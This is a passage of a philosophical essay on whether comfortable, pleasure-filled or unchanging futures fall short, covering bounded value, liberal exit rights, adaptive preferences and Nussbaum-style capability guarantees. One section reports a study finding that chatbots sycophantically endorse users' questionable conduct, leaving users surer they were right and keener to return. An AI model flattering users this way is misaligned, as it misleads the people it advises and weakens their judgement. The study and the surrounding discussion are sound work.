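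MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most views with an upper limit on value are not easygoing, though they look it. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only a little. Over such a small range the value curve is nearly straight, so the view behaves like a linear one. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view handles bad things. When good and bad have separate curves, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars could score below 0.5 because one star system was full of misery. Only a view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is easygoing, and it has strange results. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by a larger number of happy galaxies, the future would score zero, and adding a single happy solar system could make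 that future mostly great.

This argument helps perfectionists less than they might expect. On linear views, the unchanging world fails mainly because it is small or inefficient, and sameness is not a flaw in itself. As Forethought explains, the best future on a linear view repeats the single most valuable arrangement of matter as many times as possible. That arrangement might be a planet with a long and varied history or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. In the second case, the ideal future would be more monotonous than the unchanging world.

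### Trading safety against quality

A guarantee of survival can affect how good the future is as well as whether there is one. Forethought separates the two effects with a formula. Let P be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. The subscript *x* refers to some action, and *b* to the baseline in which nobody takes it. The action's overall effect is

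(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain or loss from changing how good the future will be if humanity avoids catastrophe.

The paper applies this distinction to an imaginary case. New biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone, and governments are considering a strong world government. It would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If the baseline future is worth 1, the first term is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and the second is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the world government would do more harm than good.

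The result depends entirely on the invented numbers. With a 10% risk of extinction, the same government would be worth +0.05. The 5% loss also combines lost diversity with authoritarian rule, and most people would object to authoritarian rule even if they were indifferent to the loss of diversity. The calculation does show that a small permanent loss can outweigh a small reduction in risk. A perfectionist who thinks that cultural sameness reduces the future's value by even 2% has a reason to reject a guarantee that removes a 1% risk but produces that sameness.

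Bostrom's rule of thumb was to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Following it means choosing the world government, because a loss of 5% is not drastic enough to count as a catastrophe. His reason for the rule was that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. If so, minimal guarantees could be nearly all that humanity needs, since people who stay safe and free will work out the rest. Forethought replies that people may discover what is good and not care, or may avoid finding out. The unchanging world fails in a less sinister way, because its people are comfortable enough to stop looking for what is good.

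### The case for being satisfied with comfort

Many people will think this demands too much of the future. A world in which a hundred billion people are happy and free is wonderful, and it seems perverse to complain that it achieves only a tiny fraction of what was possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* shares this intuition, and cannot identify any future so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

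*Bounded value* makes sense of that judgement. On this view, the value of a world rises with the well-being in it but never passes some upper limit. The hyperbolic tangent, for example, climbs steeply from 0 and then flattens just below 1. If the unchanging world contains two units of well-being, it scores 0.964. A more inventive world with twice as much scores 0.999, which is less than four hundredths higher, so a comfortable world would be nearly as good as any.

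A bounded view also avoids endorsing gambles that most people find absurd, in which someone gives up a good thing for a minute chance of something astronomically better. But it would make the value of helping people today depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt or live in distant galaxies. Badness also seems to have no limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad. If only goodness has a limit, even a tiny chance of a vast hell could outweigh everything good about survival, and extinction would look attractive.

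Someone unsure between bounded and linear views could try to average them. In an example from Forethought, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on each of two bounded views and almost nothing on an unbounded one, so with equal confidence in all three it scores about 0.53. The answer changes if the views disagree about how much is at stake. A cautious plan might have a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction, while an ambitious plan might have a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. Some plausible methods of averaging favour the cautious plan and another favours the ambitious one, and philosophers have not agreed on a method.

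Gambles give a more direct test of how bad sameness is. Suppose somebody could replace the unchanging world with common-sense utopia, but only by running some risk of extinction. A person who would accept a risk of up to 5% values the unchanging world at 95% of common-sense utopia. Probably few people would accept a risk as high as 50%. Some of their reluctance may come from a sense that it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives, in which case the test overstates how much they value the unchanging world. Still, it suggests that most people would regard the sameness as a real but moderate loss, much less bad than an existential catastrophe.

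### Is change good in itself?

A critic of the unchanging world still has to say what it lacks, and the answer is probably not change for its own sake. A world could change constantly without anyone discovering or creating anything, for example if everyone adopted new customs each century by drawing them at random from a fixed list. Few people would think that world much better than the unchanging one.

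Variety has a better claim to be good in itself. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, observes that many people see reasons to prevent the extinction of species besides possible medicines and the pleasures of birdwatching. Someone could feel the same about languages and ways of life. But a thousand different cultures could each stay the same for ever, so the value of variety is a reason to avoid a single worldwide culture but not a reason to avoid stagnation.

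The lack of discovery and creation explains more of what bothers people about the unchanging world. Parfit counts both among the best things in life, and both require somebody to produce something new. This is a perfectionist reason, though, and perfectionists disagree about how strong it is. On many conservative and religious views, technological progress could destroy virtuous or spiritually enlightened ways of life. A believer whose faith had spread to every planet and stayed pure for ten thousand years might regard the unchanging world as a triumph.

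The most widely appealing reason to think a contented civilisation can fail is that people make moral mistakes without noticing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even the victims of slavery and the subjugation of women often did not see that these practices were wrong. If humanity had settled into an unchanging culture in 1700, it would have kept its moral errors. The people of the unchanging world have abolished slavery and torture, but their contentment doesn't show that they have no mistakes left to correct. Farm animals or digital minds could be suffering from any remaining mistakes, with nobody recording their complaints.

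A hedonist can accept this argument as easily as an Aristotelian, because a culture that never examines itself could also be wrong about how to produce pleasure. The argument supports the *ability* to change, so it gives us little reason to object to a society that regularly questions its customs and finds them worth keeping. It also leaves open the opposite danger, that values might drift into something worthless while everyone calls it progress, so a civilisation that can change needs some way to tell improvement from decay.

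Comparison with other societies would help, because in a varied world someone who leaves home can see that another society manages without a practice everyone at home thinks necessary. People in the unchanging world have no other society to compare with theirs.

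## Does free choice make a degraded future acceptable?

Nobody forces the people of the three test worlds to live as they do. People with implants can ask the machines to switch the implants off, and no law stops anyone in the unchanging world from writing a song. Many liberals would therefore find these worlds acceptable. They would say that if adults knowingly choose a way of life, harm no one by it and can give it up, then nobody has wronged them, even if philosophers think their lives are poor.

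### The man who counts grass

The best-known example in favour of this answer is in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999). Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life they would choose if they were fully aware of the relevant facts and had thought carefully about the consequences. He imagines an intelligent man who earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepts that a life centred on counting grass is good for this man.

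The grass-counter example supports the pleasure world less than it seems to. Rawls says he would first look for another explanation, for instance that the man is neurotic and counts grass to avoid other people. He accepts that counting grass is the man's good only if it is the man's nature to enjoy nothing else and he cannot feasibly be changed. The owner of an implant meets neither condition. She could enjoy many things before she had it, and she could presumably learn to enjoy them again. By Rawls's definition, her good depends on what she would choose if she knew everything relevant about both lives, and the example gives no evidence of what she would choose.

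Rawls expects most people to want more than simple pleasures. According to his *Aristotelian Principle*, other things being equal, people enjoy using their trained abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities grow and the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will usually prefer chess. But training gets progressively harder, so people stop when the added enjoyment is no longer worth the effort. Rawls thinks the tendency to prefer more complex activities is so strong that people will find their culture "dull and empty" if their institutions leave no room for it.

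This is a claim about psychology, and it is more reassuring about some futures than others. People in the idle world would probably take up increasingly elaborate games and crafts. But in the pleasure world an implant gives intense delight without effort, so the claim's condition that other things be equal is not met.

### Many communities and a way out

Nozick's version of the liberal answer, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is a political system he calls a *framework for utopia*. People may form whatever communities they like, join any that will admit them and leave when they wish, but they may not force their own ideal on anyone else. He lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra and the Buddha, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He also doubts that anyone could design the best society in advance, even if one kind were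 best for everybody. He would rather let people try many communities, abandon the ones they dislike and copy the ones that work.

The communities Nozick describes need not be liberal. They may restrict books and sexual behaviour, or insist that every member share equally. Perfectionists could therefore found a town devoted to philosophy and music if they persuaded people to live there. Nozick also says that people are free to stagnate if they wish.

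Liberals can add that forcing people into better lives may not work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that an activity improves a person's life only if that person endorses its value. If so, officials who switched off a woman's implant and forced her to take a pottery class whose value she didn't endorse would take away her pleasure and give her very little in return.

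Nozick's process, in which people try communities and leave the ones they don't like, depends on which communities they can try and how well they can judge them. In the unchanging world there is only one kind of community to try, and in the pleasure world people judge their communities while in constant bliss. So even when a choice is formally free, we may learn little from it about what people would want in better conditions.

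### Were there any alternatives?

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that choosing for oneself requires an adequate range of options. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive. The man can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear, but he doesn't direct his own life in any serious sense.

Someone in the pleasure world has at least one serious alternative, the settlement of people who live without implants. How good it is depends on facts the description leaves out. If the settlement has schools, doctors and a few million lively inhabitants, refusing an implant is a real option. If it consists of forty lonely people on poor land, a young adult might accept the implant just to avoid joining them.

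Nozick would reply that nobody owes her a better settlement. If four men propose to a woman, her decision greatly affects all of them, but the three she rejects have no right to a say in it. Likewise, if almost everyone wants to live in communist communities and no other kind can survive, the lone dissenter has to conform, but the others have not violated his rights, because they were entitled to choose whom to live with.

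This reply defends the neighbours well, since they don't have to give up their implants to keep a young woman company. It is less convincing as a defence of people who write permanent terms for all of humanity. They can arrange for some of the wealth that machines produce to support other ways of life, at little cost to anyone. They need only make sure the options differ greatly, without ranking them.

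According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile, so a government that removes a worthless option, or makes it more expensive, may do no harm. The encyclopedia gives the example of a ban on dangerous recreational drugs that saves many people from ruin and restricts the individuality of only a few. Someone could defend a ban on implants in the same way, but they would first have to show that a life of engineered pleasure is worthless, and the evidence about pleasure and reality is too mixed to show that. Other liberals reject the whole approach because they regard control over one's own life as a right that others must respect even when interference would be better for the person.

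### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster described *adaptive preferences*, which people form when they stop wanting what they cannot have, usually without noticing. He illustrated them with the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those people form by deliberately training themselves to want something else.

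The economist Amartya Sen has argued that deprived people often adjust in this way, so their contentment is a poor guide to how they are doing. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only about one in forty widows, although widows were among the most neglected people in the region. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has made similar arguments about poor women in India who accepted hunger and unequal pay as normal until they learned of alternatives.

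In the idle world, the young woman who wanted to be a doctor might lose interest in medicine after a few years. That alone would not make her later contentment suspect. Someone who takes up swimming after losing a leg has also adapted, and so has anyone who stops hoping to play football for Brazil. Most sensible people have made such adjustments, so a test that counted every one as suspect would be too broad.

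Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), builds a view of the good life into the definition of adaptive preference. Roughly, she counts a preference as adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person would probably give it up after reflection in better conditions. The swimmer's preference doesn't meet this definition, but building in a view of flourishing makes the test perfectionist. Anyone who uses it to show that the idle world is degraded must first decide that idleness conflicts with basic flourishing. Khader has severe deprivation in mind, which is very different from a comfortable life of friends, travel and games.

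Liberals also worry that the idea lets officials overrule people's choices. Anyone who dislikes a nun's vocation or a farmer's politics can say that they would think differently with a better upbringing. If the nun or farmer protests, the protest can be dismissed because it comes from the preference in question. The same reasoning would apply to philosophers' own preferences, since most philosophers grew up among people who admired books.

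According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perfectionists answer that treating people as capable of mistakes does not insult them, since governments already do so when they enforce disputed views about justice. But a government that wrongly suspects an adaptive preference and acts on that suspicion can do great damage. It is safer to give people the missing options and see whether they still want what they wanted before. Such a trial fits Khader's last condition, and she favours working out changes with the people concerned rather than imposing them. If the young woman keeps choosing her games after living for a year in a town where people still need doctors, others should believe that this is what she wants.

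### Wants made to order

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state conditions people from infancy to accept the lives it assigns them. Nurses show books and flowers to infants of a lower caste, then frighten them with sirens and electric shocks until they shrink from both. Children hear recorded slogans in their sleep. The adults like their work and take a pleasant drug called soma, and most would refuse any other life. There is a way out for those who become too independent, who go to live on islands with others like them, but the authorities decide who goes.

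Every upbringing shapes what people want, so the complaint against Huxley's nurses cannot only be that they shape children's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that no government can avoid influencing its citizens' preferences by non-rational means, whether it intends to or not. Huxley's nurses differ because they destroy the ability to reconsider. A child whose parents love the violin can give it up at fifteen, but an infant who has learned to panic at the sight of a book will probably never find out what books contain. A liberal can object to destroying that ability without taking any view on the value of reading.

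AI systems can already affect how people judge themselves, though they don't condition people as thoroughly as Huxley's nurses do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

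Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then measured the effects of such flattery. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own past in an eight-turn chat with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. On a seven-point scale, those who received endorsement rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right than those who did not. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or make amends, and 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. In another experiment, participants who believed that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much.

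The "dependence" in the title refers only to people's stated willingness to use the chatbot again after one exchange. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from critical chatbots making people humbler rather than flattering ones making them surer. Flattery also confirms wishes that people already have, whereas Huxley's state creates new ones. The results still matter for exit, because people who leave a way of life usually have to conclude that they were wrong about something, and Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer chatbots that make this conclusion less likely. Developers who compete for users therefore have little reason to make their chatbots less flattering.

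A liberal can point out that adults have always been free to choose flattering friends. But a flattering friend does not usually advise millions of people at once, and most people have other friends who disagree. The liberal remedy would be to keep several independent sources of advice available and to forbid their owners to steer users in secret. Labelling AI replies would not be enough, since participants were no less influenced when they knew they were reading one.

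### Choices that cannot be undone

John Stuart Mill defended people's freedom to run their own lives badly, but he made an exception for selling oneself into slavery. He wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free". He argued that others should leave a man's choices alone out of respect for his liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all his later liberty in one act.

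Nozick disagreed, believing that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery and would also let them bind themselves never to do so. The specimen floor matches Mill's view, since it bans slavery even for volunteers. So even a thin floor can override consent without specifying what makes a life good.

A pleasure implant could bind its owner more tightly than a contract binds a slave, because a slave can still long to be free. If constant delight leaves the owner unable to want anything else, she will never use her right to switch the implant off. Hardly anyone in the pleasure world asks to stop, but that would then be no evidence that they approve of their choice. A better test would be to pause every implant long enough for any craving to pass, and let the owners spend that time with friends and interesting things to do. If nine out of ten then asked for the implant back,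 their answer would deserve a great deal of respect.

Nozick's experience machine had such breaks, since its users came out every two years. But the framework he defends in the same book forbids anyone to impose waiting periods or compulsory information on people joining a new community if the purpose is to correct supposed defects in their decisions. A compulsory pause would seem to break that rule unless the owner had agreed to it beforehand. Liberals who follow Mill can accept the pause more easily, because it protects her power to choose and leaves the decision to her.

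Forbidding every irreversible choice would be absurd, since people have children and emigrate for good. But a parent or an emigrant can still regret the decision, learn from it and warn others. Death is a harder comparison because, like permanent bliss, it ends a person's ability to reconsider. A liberal who lets a dying patient choose death can hardly forbid the same patient permanent bliss. However, countries that permit assisted dying usually require repeated requests and an assessment by doctors. By the same reasoning, a permanent implant might be acceptable after careful review for someone in unbearable pain, while a healthy twenty-year-old would get one with pauses in which to reconsider.

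### People who never chose

Suppose every founder of the unchanging world freely agreed to its customs. Over ten thousand years, with 25 years to a generation, the founders would be one generation in four hundred, and everyone else would have been born into that world. Nozick accepts that parents' consent does not bind their children. If all the adults in his framework signed away their freedom, he says, the framework would start working again when their children came of age.

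A formal right to leave may be of little use to those children. They may speak no other language, own nothing, and have no skills that outsiders need, and leaving might mean never seeing their parents again. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick concedes that it is more reasonable to tell people not to join a community they dislike than to tell them to leave one where they have put down roots. He suggests that members could insist on a contract that compensates them if the community changes, and use the money to move away. But newborn children cannot negotiate contracts. Nozick says that somebody must make sure children learn about the alternatives, but he admits that a strict community may not want its young to hear of a sexually free one a hundred miles away, and he leaves the problem unsolved.

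The United States Supreme Court faced a mild form of this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas dissented in part. He thought the court should ask the children, because one who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut might need more schooling. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should not close off important options before children are old enough to choose among them.

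Liberals reply that no childhood can keep every future open. Someone who grows up speaking Welsh on a farm will not also grow up speaking Mandarin in a city. If every community had to prepare its children equally well for life in all the others, the communities would become more alike, and people would have less reason to leave one for another. A modest rule avoids most of this danger. It could require that children learn to read, meet people who live differently, acquire a skill useful elsewhere, and receive enough money to move when they reach adulthood, while still letting parents teach them that the outside world is wicked.

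Such a rule would change the pleasure world considerably. Machines raise its children among adults who nearly all have implants, so the children seldom see anyone build a career or a long friendship. Under the rule, they would need to spend part of their youth with people who live without implants, then live as adults for some years before deciding whether to get one.

### Who enforces the right to leave?

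A community that wants to keep its members will not reliably let them go, so some outside body has to protect the right to leave. Nozick gives this task to a central authority, which would also stop communities from invading each other. It would have to handle awkward cases, such as a doctor who wants to leave a town that paid for her training on the understanding that she would stay, a father who wants to leave his children behind, or a thief who wants to escape punishment. Even a reasonable-sounding rule about debts can stop people from leaving. In 1972 the Soviet Union began to charge emigrants for their higher education, at prices few could afford.

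Nozick claimed that his framework needs only a minimal state, one that does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies this, according to the blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* There is reason to doubt Nozick's claim where children are concerned, because an authority that inspects schools, informs the young about other communities and pays for their travel does much more than a minimal state.

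An authority that protects the right to exit everywhere is the one institution that nobody can leave. If it became corrupt, a person who fled to another planet would still be under its power. The specimen floor's ban on a permanent single ruler would therefore have to apply to the enforcer itself. For example, its powers could be divided among bodies that check each other and regularly replace their members. The problem is worse if machines do the enforcing, since people who have left public affairs to machines for generations may be unable to notice when the machines stop enforcing the rules properly. Nozick thought the form of the authority should stay open to improvement. That is sensible, but it means the right to exit can be permanent only if the arrangements that protect it can change.

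### Which worlds would survive?

A properly protected right to choose would exclude the pleasure world as it stands. People with implants never get a pause to reconsider, and children grow up knowing little else. The right could permit a revised version in which people know other lives at first hand, receive implants only as adults and reaffirm the choice at intervals. It is uncertain how many people would choose implants on these terms. The surveys suggest that a constant high would appeal to far fewer people than a rich simulated life, but none of the respondents had tried either.

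The unchanging world passes more of the tests. Its people have varied work, families and a share in government, which may be an adequate range of options even within one culture. The main fault is that people who leave one town can only move to another like it. They would need the right and the means to found something new, and their schools would have to teach that people once lived in other ways. A liberal would have no objection if they had all this and still preferred their old way of life.

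The sameness probably wouldn't last, though. If each generation had just a 1% chance of founding a lasting community with its own customs, the chance that none would do so in four hundred generations would be about 2%. The 1% figure is invented, and the calculation treats generations as independent even though they copy each other. But among billions of people with the taste for complexity that Rawls describes, the true chance per generation might well be higher.

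The idle world would need almost no changes to meet a requirement of free choice. Its people are awake and informed, and can change their minds at any time. If some of them miss being needed, they can found a town that does without the machines, and the young woman can practise medicine there. Adults who move to the town accept the risk of a worse diagnosis, but a sick child there has not. The specimen floor guarantees medical care to everyone, so the town would have to let the machines treat its children. She would be a real doctor for her adult patients, though they would know that they could get better treatment by leaving. If most people visited the town and then went home to their games, there would be little to criticise in how they chose, so a perfectionist who still objected would have to criticise what they chose.

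## What would a guarantee of flourishing say, and could it backfire?

A perfectionist who wants more than free choice has to say what a guarantee should promise. That is harder than criticizing a thin floor, because a permanent promise has to be clear enough to enforce and safe enough to keep. The four sample clauses below, invented for illustration like the specimen floor, range from the most demanding to the least.

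1. *Outcome clause*: every adult has close friends, understands a good deal about the world and achieves some difficult things.
2. *Capability clause*: everyone has a real and ample opportunity to live well in each area on an agreed list.
3. *Conditions clause*: every child gets a broad education, communities get the help they need to keep up demanding practices such as music, science and sport, and nobody alters a mind in a way that its owner cannot undo.
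4. *Revision clause*: no generation makes an arrangement that later generations cannot review and reverse.

The outcome clause depends most on a particular view of the good life, since its drafters have to decide what such a life contains. The revision clause depends on hardly any such view, so a minimal guarantee could include it.

### Promising the result

The outcome clause would rule out the pleasure world, but somebody would have to enforce it. Suppose a man prefers to live alone and has no close friends. Officials would then be in breach of the clause. They might respond by assigning him a companion and making the two have dinner every week, but that wouldn't make them friends.

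Immanuel Kant held that nobody can have a duty to perfect other people, because a person's perfection lies in setting their own ends, which no one else can do for them. Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman writing in the 1790s, thought that a state that tries to improve its citizens harms them by making them more alike and sapping their energy. Mill, who took the epigraph of *On Liberty* from Humboldt, added that people exercise judgement and self-control only when they choose for themselves, and not when others steer them along a good path.

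These arguments are stronger for some goods than for others. They hold for friendship, but children who are made to learn to read gain real knowledge even if they would rather be outside. Aristotle thought that even virtue starts with habits that parents and laws impose, since people become just by doing just things. Compulsion can therefore help people begin a good life, which is a reason for compulsory schooling but a much weaker reason for compelling adults.

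The perfectionist's usual answer is to promote good lives indirectly. A government cannot make anyone a musician, but it can pay for teachers and concert halls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hurka's view that coercion is a clumsy way to pursue perfectionist goals, and suggests that subsidies or new options often work better. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that even subsidies can be manipulative, because a government that changes the payoffs treats people as unable to judge the options on their merits. His objection is weaker when the support only helps people make up their own minds, as a course on several religions might, or when a government pays for music because it thinks music is worth having and not to improve anybody.

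Subsidies face a more practical problem in the test worlds, where everyone already has plenty. Subsidizing violin lessons makes no difference if they are already free. But *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) suggests that human attention and care may stay scarce even if AI makes intelligence and production abundant. The most useful support would then be other people, such as a teacher who listens, fellow players and an audience. People who don't need money are hard to hire for these roles, so the clause would depend on volunteers.

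An outcome clause also needs a way to measure flourishing. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose measures of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They combine people's own reports with data on behaviour and circumstances, which matters because everyone in the pleasure world would report a perfect life. They also want to guard against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people have a reason to raise it. If a government counted registered friendships, for example, people would soon register friends they never saw. Ruan and colleagues say their framework still needs field trials, and they do not offer it as a ready-made reward function, the score that an AI system learns to raise. An untested measure is an even worse basis for a permanent promise than for a reward function, because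 nobody could adjust the promise when the measure failed.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

The capability clause avoids compulsion by promising opportunities instead of results. A *capability* is a real opportunity to do or be something, and a *functioning* is actually doing or being it. Nussbaum (2011), in *The Central Capabilities*, borrows an example from Sen to explain the difference. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the one who is fasting could eat. Nussbaum thinks a just society must bring everyone above a threshold in ten capabilities:

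1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: having good health, food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from assault, and having choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using the mind in ways that an adequate education has developed, with freedom of expression and worship.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving, and feeling gratitude and justified anger.
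6. Practical reason: forming a view of the good and planning one's own life.
7. Affiliation: living with other people, caring about them and having their equal respect.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking an effective part in politics, owning property and seeking work on equal terms.

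A capability requires more than permission. Nussbaum distinguishes *internal capabilities*, such as trained skills and confidence, from *combined capabilities*, which are internal capabilities together with the social conditions for using them. A fluent critic who would go to prison for speaking has only the internal capability. Someone who is free to criticise the government but never learned to read or argue has neither. The capability clause is therefore much stricter than the specimen floor's right to leave. A young woman in the pleasure world is free to refuse an implant, but if she has hardly ever seen a friendship or a career, she has little opportunity to have one.

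Nussbaum selects the capabilities on her list by considering what a life worthy of human dignity requires. She does not derive them from human nature, since people also have a natural capacity for cruelty, and she leaves out harmless but trivial abilities, such as whistling "Yankee Doodle" while standing on one's head. Selecting capabilities this way makes a clause built on her list thick, although she intends the list for political purposes only and hopes that people with very different beliefs can accept it. She describes the list as open-ended in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003) and expects criticism to change it, so she would presumably not want its wording fixed for ever.

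### Everyone could flourish, and nobody does

Suppose reformers add the safeguards that free choice requires to the pleasure world: good schooling, ten adult years without an implant, and regular pauses to reconsider. Everyone still accepts an implant and returns to it after every pause. They have the opportunities on Nussbaum's list but use almost none of them. The capability clause permits this world, although it is very close to the one the perfectionist wanted to prevent.

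Nussbaum concedes that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if people never used them and slept all through life. But she thinks opportunities are valuable in themselves, because they are areas of freedom, and she does not want governments to push adults into particular functionings. Her example is the Amish, who believe it is wrong for them to take part in politics but support other citizens' right to vote. A right to vote is compatible with their beliefs, but compulsory voting would violate them.

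The philosopher Richard Arneson disagrees about health and would let governments promote healthy living itself. Nussbaum allows only a few exceptions. She accepts compulsory education for children and would ban slavery even by voluntary contract. She also thinks governments must treat people with respect whether or not they ask for it. She illustrates this with an imaginary government that gives every citizen a penny, sells respectful treatment for a penny, and humiliates anyone who keeps the coin. She thinks people can reasonably disagree about hard drugs and other choices that may destroy an adult's capabilities, and she mostly leaves these to ordinary politics. Pleasure implants belong in the same category, so her theory leaves open whether to allow them.

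Some capabilities would not survive if everyone stopped using them. Nussbaum observes that people usually acquire a skill by exercising it, and may lose it without the opportunity to use it. Affiliation also depends on what other people do. If 99 of the 100 people in a village spend their lives on implants, the last one is free to make friends but has nobody to befriend. The village would fail the capability clause even before that person gave up. In the repaired pleasure world, the opportunity for friendship might last, because young people who do not yet have implants could keep each other company. A world in which a tenth of the people teach, make music and form friendships while the rest lie in bliss would satisfy the clause even more easily.

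It would also be hard to find out whether people who never flourish could do so. Nussbaum notes that observers usually infer a capability from its exercise, as when they conclude that poor people in an Indian state are able to vote because many of them do. If nobody used an opportunity, inspectors would have no such evidence. A capability clause could therefore treat very low use as a warning. If hardly anyone made music, for example, an independent body would have to provide teachers and companions for a trial period and see what people did. This would oblige the authorities to act without requiring anyone else to take part.

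How much the remaining gap matters depends on why someone wanted a guarantee. A perfectionist who believes a community owes its members help towards a good life could be satisfied, because the community has given that help. One who cares whether good lives actually exist would still object, and only an outcome clause could answer that objection.

### Enough, or as much as possible?

Both the outcome clause and the capability clause have to specify a level. They could require the highest level possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of perfectionism that demands the greatest development of all human beings at all times. No society could keep that guarantee, since people could nearly always develop a little further. In principle, it could also require sacrificing people with little potential for the sake of those with more. A society can keep a guarantee that sets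 a threshold instead, and a threshold protects every person separately.

Nussbaum wants thresholds that are "aspirational but not utopian", with each nation setting its own within limits. She does not allow a country to make up for a shortfall in one capability with a surplus in another. When two capabilities conflict, any choice wrongs somebody, and the government should look for a way to end the conflict. She gives the example of poor parents in India who kept their children out of school because the family needed the children's wages. Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more than the lost wages, and nearly eliminated illiteracy.

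Ruan applies a similar rule to an economy with AGI. In this theory, an institution or technology has value if it adds to people's lasting capability to flourish, and gains in one respect may offset losses in another only above certain floors. The floors cover:

- basic flourishing, including health, material security and protection from severe isolation
- agency, including meaningful consent, a way out and the chance to appeal to a human being
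- distribution, so that small gains for many people cannot hide severe harm to a few
- the natural systems that people depend on

Suppose that inspectors rate two communities from 0 to 10 for pleasure, friendship and achievement, and that the floor for each is 4. The first community scores 10, 10 and 1, and the second scores 6, 6 and 6. The first has the higher total, 21 to 18, but it fails under the floor rule because nothing can make up for an achievement score of 1.

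A floor also hides, without solving, a problem with the pleasure world, where nobody could say how much pleasure would make up for the loss of everything else. If friendship has a floor, the pleasure world fails however intense the pleasure is, but the weights are still missing. The floor implies that no amount of delight could replace what a person just below the line lacks, while a person just above it may give up a little friendship for a little comfort. Parfit had the same trouble when he tried to draw a line between Mozart and muzak. Ruan's theory also allows steep penalties in place of hard floors, which would remove the sudden jump, but somebody would have to choose how steep they are. Ruan accepts that floors and weights are not technical facts and need democratic and constitutional justification.

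### Guaranteeing the conditions

The conditions clause promises things that make flourishing more likely and leaves people to do the rest. Its drafters should choose conditions that support many goods at once. Nussbaum borrows the term *fertile functioning* from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit for a functioning that tends to promote other capabilities. Her example is Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat, India, who had left an abusive husband. A loan from a women's organisation meant she did not have to go back to him, and helped her earn a living, take part in politics and make friends. Education often has similarly wide effects.

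Before that, Vasanti had borrowed from her brothers. She already had many of the same opportunities, but her brothers could have demanded the money back or turned her out of the house at any time. Wolff and de-Shalit call what she lacked *capability security*, and they found that it mattered enormously to immigrants they worked with in Britain and Israel. This supports guarantees in general, since people plan their lives differently when they can rely on a school or an income. Nussbaum adds that a constitution provides this security only if people can reach the courts and have good reason to trust the judges.

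The clause supports shared practices because people may lose them along with their jobs. As Ruan points out, work provides routine, esteem, company and skill as well as income, so replacing it is an improvement only if other institutions provide these things. Ruan imagines two firms that use identical AI systems to halve the hours of work needed per unit of output. One dismisses staff quickly and passes most of the gains to its shareholders. The other shortens the working week, shares its profits and moves people into mentoring and care. The firms' productivity figures look alike, but their workers' lives differ greatly. In the idle world nobody has a necessary job, so choirs, congregations, sports leagues and amateur laboratories would have to provide the routine, esteem, company and skill that people once got from work.

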